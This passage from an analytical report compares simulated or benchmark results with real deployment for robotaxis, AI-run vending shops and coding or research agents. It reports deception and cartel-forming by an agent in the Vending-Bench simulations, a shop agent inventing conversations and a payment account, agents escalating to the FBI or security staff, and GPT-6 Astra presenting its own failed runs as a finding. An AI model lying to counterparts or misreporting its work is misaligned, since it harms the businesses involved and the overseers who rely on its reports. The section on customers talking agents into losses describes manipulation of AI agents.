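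Waymo chose the method for that comparison, so independent work is valuable. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety examined about 50 million of Waymo's driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 and found 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than for human drivers in the same places, according to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026). Waymo's rate was higher than the human rate only in Austin, where it did not open to the public until 2025, so that result probably comes from relatively few miles. The 68% and 82% figures cover different kinds of crash over different years, so they do not conflict.

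None of this settles whether Waymo's cars are safe on freeways. Waymo's benchmark is the human crash rate on surface streets, and analysts cited by Quartz (2026) caution that the data come only from urban roads the company had mapped in advance. An earlier Waymo paper covering 56.7 million miles found 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections than the benchmark. Freeways have no ordinary intersections, so Waymo's advantage could well be smaller there.

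Deaths are also too rare for a firm comparison. At the rate RAND used, human drivers would have had about three deaths in 270 million miles. Waymo's cars have been involved in fatal crashes, including one in San Francisco in January 2025 in which a speeding car hit an empty Waymo that had stopped in traffic. RAND's test for a clean record assumes no deaths, so it no longer applies. Waymo has also changed its software many times, so no single version has driven all those miles.

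### Permits, costs and public trust

Arizona placed few conditions on driverless cars, so it is the best place to see whether the technology or regulation delayed the service. Waymo kept safety drivers in most of its Phoenix cars until 2020, eleven years after the project began, even though the state did not require them. Permits therefore cannot explain why the first service took so long.

Permits mattered more in California. Waymo was giving its own employees driverless rides in San Francisco in 2022, but it could not charge the public for them until the state gave approval in August 2023. In August 2026 the state let Waymo serve more of the Bay Area and Los Angeles and enter Sacramento and San Diego (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Waymo gets regulatory approval to scale up robotaxi service across California*). Such rules delay a service by a year or more in some cities and not at all in others.

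The cars were also expensive for taxis. In 2021 Waymo's chief executive, John Krafcik, said that a fully equipped car cost no more than a moderately equipped Mercedes S-Class. Waymo's next design cut the number of cameras from 29 to 13. But a shortage of vehicles probably did not hold the company back in its early years, since it put only a small fraction of its planned 20,000 Jaguars on the road. Production matters more now that the service works and Waymo wants thousands of extra cars.

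Mapping a city in advance takes time, but Waymo's rapid expansion in October 2026 suggests that mapping is not the main constraint today. Remote staff can be a bottleneck when many cars need help at once. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars encountered thousands of dark traffic lights. The cars could treat these as four-way stops, but sometimes sent requests for remote staff to confirm this, and the surge of requests left cars blocking streets. Waymo suspended its service in the city that evening.

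In a 2025 survey by the American Automobile Association, only 13% of US drivers said they would trust a self-driving car to drive them. Yet Waymo's growth suggests that it had little trouble finding passengers. Distrust probably slows deployment more through regulators than through a lack of passengers, since regulators can suspend a whole service after one bad crash, as California did with Cruise.

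Developers spent nearly all of the thirteen years between the Urban Challenge and the Phoenix service improving the cars and finding out how reliable they were. The two are hard to separate, because a car may be safe enough a year or more before its developers have driven enough miles to know it. Although Waymo already had permission to operate in Phoenix, the service stayed small for its first few years, which suggests that costs were high and that the company still had weaknesses to fix. Since 2023, production and local permits have probably accounted for much more of the delay. The freeway ban is a legal restriction, but California imposed it because the cars kept driving into closed lanes, and Waymo has to improve their driving to get it lifted.

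## A simulated vending business and a real one

A badly run snack shop can lose money without hurting anyone, so a company can put an AI agent in charge of one long before the agent is reliable. No responsible company would do that with a driverless taxi. In February 2025 Andon Labs, a start-up that tests AI agents, published a simulation of a vending business. By the end of March, Andon Labs and Anthropic had a language model running a real shop.

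### How Vending-Bench works

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) gave each agent $500 and charged it a $2 daily fee. The agent had to find suppliers, order stock by email, set prices and keep a 12-slot machine filled. A run ended after 2,000 messages, or earlier if the agent could not pay the fee for ten days in a row. A second agent stood in for a human worker, following written instructions to stock the machine and collect cash.

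When the agent emailed a wholesaler that really existed, the program looked up the firm online and had GPT-4o write a plausible reply. Customers never wrote or spoke. The program calculated each product's daily sales with a formula, roughly

sales = b × (1 + ε(p − p₀)/p₀) × k

where b is the product's normal sales, p is the agent's price and p₀ is a reference price. The elasticity, ε, specifies how strongly buyers react to price. If ε is −2, a price 10% above the reference cuts sales by 20%. The factor k covers the day of the week, the season, the weather and the variety of products on offer. The program then added some random variation.

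The score was the agent's net worth at the end, counting cash and unsold stock at its wholesale price. Each model had five runs, and one person with no preparation played once, for five hours:

| Player | Average net worth | Worst run |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 |
| Human (one run) | $844 | $844 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | $439 |
| GPT-4o mini | $582 | $421 |
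| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet beat the human on average, and in its best run it detected that sales rose at weekends. But in its worst run it sold nothing. A real shop gets only one run, so its owner should care about the worst runs at least as much as the average.

Most failures began when a supplier's email gave an arrival date and the agent tried to stock the machine on the morning of that date, before the goods had come. A person would have checked again later, but the agents often stopped running the business to pursue a problem that did not exist. Claude 3.5 Sonnet once declared its business closed, then tried to report the continuing $2 fees to the FBI as cybercrime. Claude 3.5 Haiku accused a supplier of keeping its money and eventually gave him one second to repay it.

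Running out of memory does not explain these breakdowns. Across the models, the day an agent's memory filled up correlated only weakly (0.17) with the day its sales stopped. In a separate test, GPT-4o mini did worse when it could keep more of its history in memory.

### Scores on the second version

Andon Labs released a harder version in November 2025. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, it added suppliers who try to exploit the agent, late or failed deliveries, and customers who demand refunds. Each run covers a simulated year and is scored only on the final money balance. The old scoring also counted unsold stock. Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept ordering new products in its highest-scoring run while older ones sat in storage.

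These are average balances on the new version, from a starting balance of $500:

| Model | Published | Average final balance |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | $1,473 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | November 2025 | $3,839 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | $5,478 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | $8,018 |
| GPT-5.4 | Spring 2026 | $6,144 |
| Claude Opus 5 | August 2026 | $11,182 |

The GPT-5.4 score appears in *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) calls the Opus 5 result a record. But Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes a test in which Opus 5 competed against machines run by GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, so the Opus 5 score may not be comparable with the others.

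Scores have risen quickly, though not with every release. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 did worse than its predecessors while behaving more honestly. Even the record, set by Opus 5, is less than a fifth of the roughly $63,000 that Andon Labs estimates a strong strategy would earn over the year, at about $206 a day once it was running. That estimate is a calculation rather than a person's actual score.

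### Claude's first month as a shopkeeper

The real shop was a small refrigerator in Anthropic's San Francisco office, with some baskets on top and an iPad for payment. Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran it for about a month under the name Claudius. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend*, Claudius chose the stock, set the prices and talked to customers on Slack. Andon Labs employees restocked the shop and secretly played the wholesaler, so its suppliers were partly simulated.

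Claudius lost money. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, Claudius said only that it would keep the request in mind. It sold Coke Zero for $3 next to a staff refrigerator where the same drink was free. For a time it told customers to send payments to an account it had made up. After one employee jokingly asked for a tungsten cube, others wanted them too, and Claudius bought a batch and sold it at a loss.

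Customers also talked Claudius into discounts. One pointed out that a 25% discount for Anthropic employees made little sense when they were nearly all of its customers. Claudius agreed and announced that it would end the discounts, but resumed them within days.

The strangest episode began on March 31, when Claudius invented a conversation with a nonexistent Andon Labs employee. The next morning it promised to deliver orders in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When people objected, it tried to alert Anthropic's security staff. It then invented a meeting in which someone explained the episode as an April Fool's joke, and went back to work. Anthropic never established the cause.

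By August 2025, Andon Labs had seven vending machines in the offices of AI and related companies, with more than 500 users and $14,000 in total sales. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* concludes that none of the agents had made a meaningful profit, even though staff regularly stepped in. During one "happy hour", an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4 sold a customer $50,000 of store credit for $1,000, then let him pay the $1,000 out of that credit. It also accepted an order for a Tesla Cybertruck at $1. After a customer questioned the finances, the agent asked Andon Labs for guidance and then cancelled the happy-hour orders.

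### The second phase

Anthropic and Andon Labs replaced Claudius's model with Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5. They gave Claudius customer records, a web browser, and an inventory system that always displayed what each item had cost. They also opened machines in New York and London. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), which covers this second phase, loss-making weeks had largely disappeared by December.

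One of the most effective changes was requiring Claudius to check prices and delivery times before it answered a request. Prices went up and waits got longer, but its promises became realistic. Adding a second agent as chief executive helped much less. Discounts fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled, and the executive approved about eight lenient requests for every one it refused. The executive used the same underlying model as Claudius and had many of the same weaknesses.

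Employees could still fool the agents. Claudius and its executive were ready to fix a price in advance for a large amount of onions in January, until someone mentioned a 1958 US law that bans onion futures. Claudius also accepted an employee's unsupported claim about how a department had voted, and announced that a staff member had become the company's real chief executive.

Anthropic also let *Wall Street Journal* reporters, who were less friendly customers, try the setups from both phases in their newsroom. Futurism reports that the agent started with $1,000, bought a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and went broke.

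### A store, a café and a conference

In April 2026 Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a San Francisco store managed by a Claude-based agent called Luna. Luna had $100,000 to spend and hired human staff, whom Andon Labs formally employs. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) relays a report that the balance had dropped to $60,000 by September and that revenue was far below the cost of running the model. A reporter who visited on a sunny weekday found no other customers and little worth buying. Axel Backlund, an Andon Labs founder, says in *When an AI agent opens a new store* that Luna can do each individual task but may lack "a strategic element".

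Luna seems harder to exploit than Claudius was. In Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026), a shopper tried unsuccessfully to bargain over a $75 hoodie. *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes a trial for a Fortune conference in which an Andon Labs agent called Vendo rejected a forged letter on hotel notepaper. But when about 25 journalists sent it dozens of requests at once, Vendo lost track of several orders and recorded purchases it had not made. It ordered everything the night before the event, and the goods only just arrived in time.

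Lukas Petersson, Backlund's co-founder, told the same conference that AI was "zero years" from being able to replace people in a vending business, and perhaps two years away at a company like Walmart. Petersson sells this technology, but he is also one of the few people who have watched it run many machines. His claim about vending is plausible for an office where customers act in good faith and staff do the physical work. Andon Market provides much weaker support for his claim about Walmart.

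### Four differences between the simulator and the shops

Liu and colleagues divide the gap between simulation and reality for language-model agents into gaps in observation, action, transition and reward. They do not discuss vending machines, but their categories help separate problems that are mixed together in accounts of the shops.

Vending-Bench gave the agent cleaner information than the real shops did. Its stock counts were correct, and the first version had no customers who could lie. In the real shops, much of the information came from people who might be joking or cheating. Luna also has to interpret photographs. It has repeatedly mistaken an electrical cover in the floor for a loose coaster and asked a clerk to remove it.

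Actions were more dependable in simulation, where the worker stocked whatever was available when asked. Luna's clerk sometimes ignores requests to check something in the back, because that would leave the shop floor unattended. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) reports that the agent at Andon Labs' café in Stockholm ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen with no stove. The agent suggested using a high-speed oven instead, and the staff had to explain that the eggs would probably explode.

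Actions also have different effects in the two businesses. In Vending-Bench, a discount raises that day's sales by a predictable amount. In Anthropic's office, customers could see on Slack that Claudius gave in under pressure, so one discount encouraged more people to ask, an effect that Vending-Bench's price formula doesn't include.

The simulator scores an agent by its balance, which does not fall when the agent breaks the law. In Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, Claude Fable 5 told a supplier it had a lower quote that did not exist, and in other simulations it formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs. A real company that did the same could face prosecution. Claudius, which ran the real business, had almost the opposite fault, which Anthropic attributes to training that rewards helpfulness. Because the two businesses were run by different models, the contrast may be due more to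 newer training than to the change of setting.

Liu and colleagues recommend testing agents under deliberately varied conditions, much as roboticists vary friction and lighting. For example, a test might make the first call to a tool fail and check whether the agent recovers. Vending-Bench 2 moved in this direction by drawing on problems from the real machines. Other simulations now cover supermarkets and online stores, and *AutoVend* (2026) extends the vending task to several sites with work to do at each. But as with driving simulators, designers can include only the tricks they have thought of or seen.

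### Whether the improvement carried over

Some real failures had appeared in simulation first. Vendo's false purchase records resemble the confusion over deliveries in Vending-Bench, and Claudius's messages to security resemble Sonnet's appeal to the FBI. Agents also forgot things in both settings. Luna dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts only after someone reminded it of the attendance policy it had written, according to Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*. But the first Vending-Bench could not show that customers might persuade an agent to give discounts, because its simulated customers could not talk to the agent.

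Performance improved in both settings during 2025, which is some evidence that progress in the simulator carried over. How much carried over is unclear, because the second phase changed the model, the tools and the instructions together, and Anthropic adds that its employees had grown tired of asking for discounts. Andon Market uses a later model but is also a much harder business, and no human manager ran a similar store for comparison. Nobody has tested the same set of models in both the simulator and a real shop, as Kadian and colleagues did with navigation robots, so the correlation between simulated and real performance can't be calculated.

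### Customer-service tests with real people

Researchers have made a more controlled comparison using τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark. An agent handles requests such as returning a purchase or changing a flight, while another language model plays the customer. Software then checks whether the agent made the right changes to the company's records. Replacing the simulated customer with a person leaves the rest of the test unchanged.

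In *Lost in Simulation* (2026), Preethi Seshadri and colleagues compared agents' performance on retail tasks with simulated customers and with human participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. The simulations underestimated agents' performance on the hardest tasks and overestimated it on moderately difficult ones. Changing the model that played the customer changed an agent's success rate by up to 9 percentage points. Agents also did worse with speakers of African American Vernacular English than with speakers of Standard American English, which an average score would hide.

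In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026), Xuhui Zhou and colleagues had 451 people work through all 165 retail and airline tasks and compared them with 31 simulated users. The simulated users were too cooperative and seldom got frustrated, so agents succeeded more often with them than with real people. More capable models did not necessarily simulate users more realistically, so improvements in models alone may not close this part of the gap.

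Even these participants were acting out assigned problems. They had no money at stake and little reason to cheat, unlike a customer who might get a free PlayStation by lying. A company could learn more by giving an agent a small share of real requests and comparing the agent's results with those of its human staff.

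## Coding and research agents: benchmark results against work inside AI companies

AI companies can roughly compare benchmark results with real work, because their researchers give real tasks to coding agents and the companies record what the agents finish. These agents are language models that can read files, write programs and run them. The same kind of agent is tested on METR's time horizon, a closely watched benchmark on which the best public models now have an even chance of completing a programming task that would take a skilled person more than three working days. In OpenAI's records, agents working alone fail more than half the time on jobs that would take a person an afternoon. Both results can be accurate, because the tasks differ and so do the ways of measuring their length.

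### How METR estimates a time horizon

A time horizon is the length of task, measured in skilled-human working time, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR estimates it. METR first pays people with an average of about five years' relevant experience to attempt its tasks, which come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The participants generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI agents and work as fast as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, an average that limits the influence of one very slow person. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses experts' estimates or the times from its own quality checks.

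Each agent then attempts every task six times, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results. One way to write the curve is

p(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β log₂(h/t)))

where p(t) is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, h is the 50% horizon, and β specifies how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the logarithm is zero and p is one half. For the 80% horizon, METR finds the point where the curve crosses 80%, which is

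h₈₀ = h × 2^(−1.39/β)

If β is 0.6, the 80% horizon is about a fifth of the 50% horizon. A model that succeeds on half of ten-hour tasks would then succeed on 80% of tasks that take about two hours.

The horizon measures the difficulty of a task, and an agent that succeeds usually finishes several times faster than a person would. An agent's success rate can also vary widely among tasks at its 50% horizon. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

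METR's tasks are self-contained, software can score the results, and the people who do them start with little or no background. METR therefore compares a two-hour task to two hours' work by a new hire or a freelancer, and thinks someone who already knew the project would be quicker. When METR timed contractors on problems from its own code in 2025, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's regular maintainers.

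### How reliable the horizons are

METR's first estimates, in March 2025, put Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 50% horizon at about 50 minutes. Horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) introduced a larger set of tasks and found the same long-run doubling time, 196 days.

The growth rate is more reliable than any single horizon. If METR's human times were all twice as long as they should be, every horizon would be twice too long, but the doubling time would stay the same. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, tried several ways of handling uncertainty about the human times, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. Accounting for people's failed attempts, which METR leaves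 out, raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest people. If it did, the longest tasks would look shorter than they are, and the true growth would be faster than measured.

The choice of curve also affects the time horizons. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that other reasonable curves lower the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35% and raise their 80% horizons by up to 100%. The logistic curve is sensitive to failures on very easy tasks, which make it shallower and push the two horizons further apart.

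Equal multiples of human time may not represent equal advances, either. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) fitted a more flexible curve to data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

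By 2026 the test was running short of tasks long enough to measure the best models. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), the tasks behind the original calculation mostly took contractors eight hours or less. In May METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Longer tasks are expensive to add. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that timing two people on each of fifty 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost more than a million dollars.

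### The November 2026 update and tasks that need judgement

On November 20, METR published results from a longer and harder set of tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, horizons grow tenfold in a year, compared with a little over threefold at the old rate. Public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours on new tasks with checkable answers. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, the models usually matched or beat the skilled people who had tried the same tasks.

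METR also included tasks that no program can score. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays an account in MIT Technology Review, describes two. In one, models designed new tests of AI ability, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In the other, models rated philosophical arguments less well than people did. Kinniment and colleagues found that models were also improving on hard-to-score tasks, so these results do not show that progress on such tasks has stopped.

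The test-design result depends on the opinions of specialists at one organisation, and another group might have found something to use. But managers also judge employees' research plans by opinion, so the task may resemble ordinary work more closely than an automatically scored programming problem does. AI would also have to do this task well to run AI research without people, because that research includes deciding what to measure.

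METR had seen a similar contrast in models before their release. In June, METR (2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. The model solved some that every public model METR had tested had failed. But on a more open-ended research task, it chose poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information.

For a later version, Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) used three further tests. Sunlight requires an agent to do open-ended research and write a report. The Budget NanoGPT Speedrun is a constrained version of a public contest to train a small language model quickly, so it can be scored by time. The third test concerns conceptual arguments. METR (2026) judged the next version, Mythos 5.2, a substantial step up on verifiable tasks, mainly because of its speedrun result and information from Anthropic. METR still thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate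 AI research and development.

### Tasks that researchers delegate at OpenAI and Google

Benchmark tasks come with complete instructions, whereas a researcher may ask an agent to find out why last night's experiment failed. On November 18, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimated how often agents finish the real tasks that the company's researchers delegate. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the success rate without human intervention rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports a rise from 13% to 35%.

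The lengths of these tasks are estimates of how long a person would take, not measured times. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a September report with the same main title, explains that an AI agent reviewed the sessions and classified the outcomes. OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain, and those may well be the ones where success is hardest to define, so the true success rate could be higher or lower than the published one.

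Agents can also help with tasks that they cannot finish alone. In the six months before the September report, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI said in the same report that it had built an automated "research intern" that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Because people direct the system, this claim is consistent with the low success rates for agents working alone.

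Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents completed 79% of checks on training runs but failed on 75% of complex coding tasks for inference software, which runs trained models. Faulty training runs often produce familiar warning signs, such as a sudden rise in error. Inference code has to work with a large existing system, where a change in one part may break another. These differences could explain the gap in success rates, though the tasks may also have differed in length.

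Google's comparable data on its own staff's use of AI, published in the model card for Gemini 4 Argon, give an even shorter horizon at 80% success than OpenAI's. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", although AI was automating some parts of the work with people still involved.

Low success rates have not prevented routine use of agents. OpenAI valued its median researcher's daily use of agents, at customer prices, at more than $600 in mid-August and $2,400 in October. Researchers posted fewer requests for help in one of OpenAI's main technical-support channels, and one support team stopped holding office hours. High-level planning remained a tiny share of what the agents wrote, and researchers OpenAI interviewed still criticised the agents' research judgement.

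A simple calculation shows why an unreliable agent can be worth using. Suppose a task would take a researcher time t, the agent succeeds with probability p, and it takes the researcher time c to explain the task and check the result. If a failed attempt leaves nothing useful, the researcher's expected time is

c + (1 − p)t

which is less than t whenever c is less than pt. For a three-hour task with a 46% success rate, delegation saves time if explaining and checking take less than about 83 minutes. In March, at 23%, the limit was about 41 minutes. A test that runs automatically can keep c very small, which helps to explain why coding agents came into daily use so early. Self-driving cars had no such period of useful unreliability, because a passenger can't check a journey afterwards and discard the bad ones.

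### Naam's comparison

METR's graph of time horizons has become a standard basis for forecasts. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* notes that the AI Futures Project called the graph the best available benchmark for extrapolating to very capable AI. The group wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025 in which AI soon automates AI research.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam (2026) compared such forecasts with the data from OpenAI and Google. He converted models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, to METR time horizons. At 80% success, his horizons for matching models were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. The horizons projected in *AI 2027* were more than 110 times as long as either company's.

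Naam argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal 80% horizon rose much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts predicted. He blames benchmark design. Designers need tasks that software can mark as right or wrong, so they leave out much of the mess of real work, even in programming.

His conversion gives the best models on September 1 an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours. He puts this at 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's, which implies internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

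Twelve minutes may look too short for agents that finish almost half of their two-to-four-hour tasks, but the two figures are compatible. METR's curve needs only two points, so we can fit it to OpenAI's success rates, treating the two groups of tasks as 2.8 and 5.7 hours long:

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on 2–4 hour tasks | 23% | 46% |
| Success on 4–8 hour tasks | 13% | 35% |
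| 50% horizon from the fitted curve | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| 80% horizon from the fitted curve | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 80% horizons are rough estimates because they are far shorter than the tasks used to calculate them. They are still close to Naam's 12 minutes, and they barely increase between March and October, while the 50% horizon more than doubles. A forecaster who uses the 80% success rate would therefore infer much slower progress from the same data than one who uses 50%.

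### Objections to the comparison

Naam's benchmark figures are conversions from another index, and one of them looks too high. Naam gives a horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% success, but METR's longest measured horizon in November was 27 hours at 50% success, and the 80% horizon should be considerably shorter. If it were a fifth of the 50% horizon, as in the earlier example, it would be about 5.4 hours. That is still 27 times OpenAI's 12 minutes, so this objection weakens the 133-fold ratio much more than the 33-fold one.

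The gap is smaller at 50% success, where METR's 27 hours is about 12 times the 2 hours and 13 minutes from the fitted curve. Part of the gap may come from how well the humans used for comparison know the code. METR's contractors start without knowing the project, and they once took 5 to 18 times as long as METR's own maintainers. If OpenAI's estimates assume a researcher who knows the code, the same task would count as much shorter at OpenAI than at METR. That could account for most of the 12-fold gap, although OpenAI describes the estimates only as the time a human would take.

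Some delegated tasks may also be impossible. A researcher can ask an agent to reproduce a result that was a fluke, or to fix an experiment that was never going to work. If a share f of the tasks is impossible at any length, the success rate becomes

S(t) = (1 − f) p(t)

where p(t) is the success rate on the rest. Let f be 15% and β again 0.6. To reach 80% overall, the agent now has to succeed on 94% of the possible tasks, and its 80% horizon shrinks to about a fifth of what it would otherwise be. Its 50% horizon shrinks by only a third. If f were more than 20%, no task would be short enough for an 80% success rate, however capable the agent. A modest number of impossible tasks could therefore explain a large part of Naam's gap at 80%, but not much of the gap at 50%.

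Impossible requests are part of real work at a company, and an agent that recognises one and explains why it can't be done is useful. But a short 80% horizon doesn't show that agents can't handle half an hour of ordinary programming.

Changes in what researchers delegate make the trend harder to interpret. The Rundown AI points out that better choices about delegation could have raised OpenAI's success rates even if the models had not improved. As agents improve, researchers may also give them vaguer and more difficult jobs of the same estimated length, which would hide some of the improvement. To separate changes in the models from changes in delegation, OpenAI could run each new model on a fixed sample of old requests.

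Other companies may get more from their agents. The Rundown AI reports Anthropic's estimate that Claude took the lead on 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% six months earlier. Claude took the lead when it did most of a task from a broad prompt while a person supervised. Claude also supplied some of the ratings. Neither this estimate nor METR's separate estimate of how much faster Anthropic's models have been improving can be converted into a time horizon. The similar figures from Google and OpenAI suggest that short horizons are not unique to one company, but Anthropic could still be ahead of both.

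Naam's case is most convincing as a warning about how to interpret time horizons. A company whose agents have a 27-hour horizon on METR's tasks cannot expect them to finish three days of research half the time. The exact multiple is unreliable because it depends heavily on the 80% threshold and on tasks that nobody could have completed.

His claim about slow improvement holds much better at 80% success than at 50%. On the fitted curve, OpenAI's 50% horizon doubled about every five months between March and October, compared with every 3.6 months on METR's tasks. If both rates continued, the gap would nearly double each year, but real-world horizons would also grow about fivefold a year. A forecaster who relied on the benchmark would badly overestimate what today's agents can do, but would overestimate their growth rate by much less.

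### METR's trials with software developers

A success rate does not show how much time an agent saves, because it leaves out the time people spend explaining the task, waiting for the agent and checking its output. In early 2025, METR measured the effect of AI on completion time directly in a randomised trial. Sixteen experienced developers brought 246 tasks from open-source projects they had contributed to for an average of five years. METR randomly allowed or prohibited AI use on each task. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used Cursor, a code editor, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

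The developers expected AI to cut their working time by 24%. They took 19% longer with it, but afterwards still believed it had cut their time by 20%. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions and spent time reviewing and correcting its code.

The tasks took about two hours on average, more than twice Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 50% horizon on METR's benchmark. The developers also knew their projects well, so they were fast without help and could judge when the AI's code fell short of the project's standards. In the earlier formula, p was low, t was small and c was large. The result doesn't contradict the benchmark, though it was a surprise at the time.

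METR began a larger trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks, and published an update in February 2026. Developers who had taken part in the first trial now finished tasks an estimated 18% faster with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% faster to 9% slower. For new recruits the estimate was 4% faster, with an interval from 15% faster to 9% slower. Both intervals include the possibility that AI had no effect on speed.

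METR believed that the real saving was larger than its estimate, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to join the trial, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. AI probably helped most on those tasks, so leaving them out would make the estimated saving too small. METR decided to redesign the experiment.

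The 19% slowdown is too old to describe current AI coding tools. The trial is more useful as a warning about self-reports, since the developers misjudged even the direction of the effect. Company surveys that ask staff how much time they saved may also be wrong, either overstating or understating the savings.

### Epoch AI's tests on its own work

The research group Epoch AI tested whether models could do its employees' jobs. In February 2026 the researcher Anson Ho gave AI several of his tasks, and it failed all of them. Epoch AI then built a larger set of tasks covering five kinds of work, including graphic design and planning research projects. It judged the results by the standards it applies to its staff (Hong, Burnham and Bye, *We tried to automate Epoch*, 2026). The models had to find the relevant background and use the necessary tools themselves.

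In October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, meeting 65% of the requirements on average. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch AI could hand the task over. It would have rejected or revised every piece of work the models submitted, so the 65% does not measure how much of the work they could do. The models also tended to miss the harder requirements. For example, they could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into experiments that someone could run.

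A small error of judgement can do a lot of damage. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and gave them too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. A program that checked only whether the code had run would have passed the work. In a design task, Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch AI's style but still produced a chart too cluttered to read easily.

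Epoch AI repeated the test in November with newer models. Kelly Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models met the standard for an employee. The six included Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which had the two highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

These tests cover a single small organisation, and its staff chose both the tasks and the standards. The requirement that work need no revision is also strict, since few employees meet it on every first draft. But an employee can usually fix a draft after a short comment, and the tests do not measure how well the models would respond to one.

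Fable 5.1 could usually make an acceptable basic chart on its first attempt, so Epoch AI now partly automates that step in its daily work and has removed the task from the test. If Epoch AI keeps removing tasks that models master, the average score could stay near 65% for years while AI takes over more of its work.

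## What the cases share and where they differ

Thirteen years passed between DARPA's Urban Challenge and Waymo's public driverless service, but AlphaDev's sorting routine was in a standard C++ library more than a year before DeepMind published it. Each lag in the table runs from the first convincing success in a simulator, contest or demonstration to the start of routine use, or to December 2026 if routine use has not begun.

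| Case | First simulated or demonstrated success | First real-world success | Routine use | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting code (AlphaDev) | 2022 or earlier | 2022 or earlier | 2022, in a C++ library | Probably under a year |
| Data-centre scheduling (AlphaEvolve) | Early 2024 or earlier | Early 2024 or earlier | By May 2024, at Google | Probably under a year |
| Coding agents | March 2024, benchmark of real bugs | 2024, customers' trials | 2025 | About 1 year |
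| Proofs in Lean | July 2024, Olympiad silver medal | 2026, open Erdős problems | May 2026 | Just under 2 years |
| Go programs | March 2016, win over Lee Sedol | The same match | 2019, as training partners | About 3 years |
| Four-legged robots' learned walking | 2019, ANYmal | 2019, the same experiments | Early 2020s | About 3 to 5 years |
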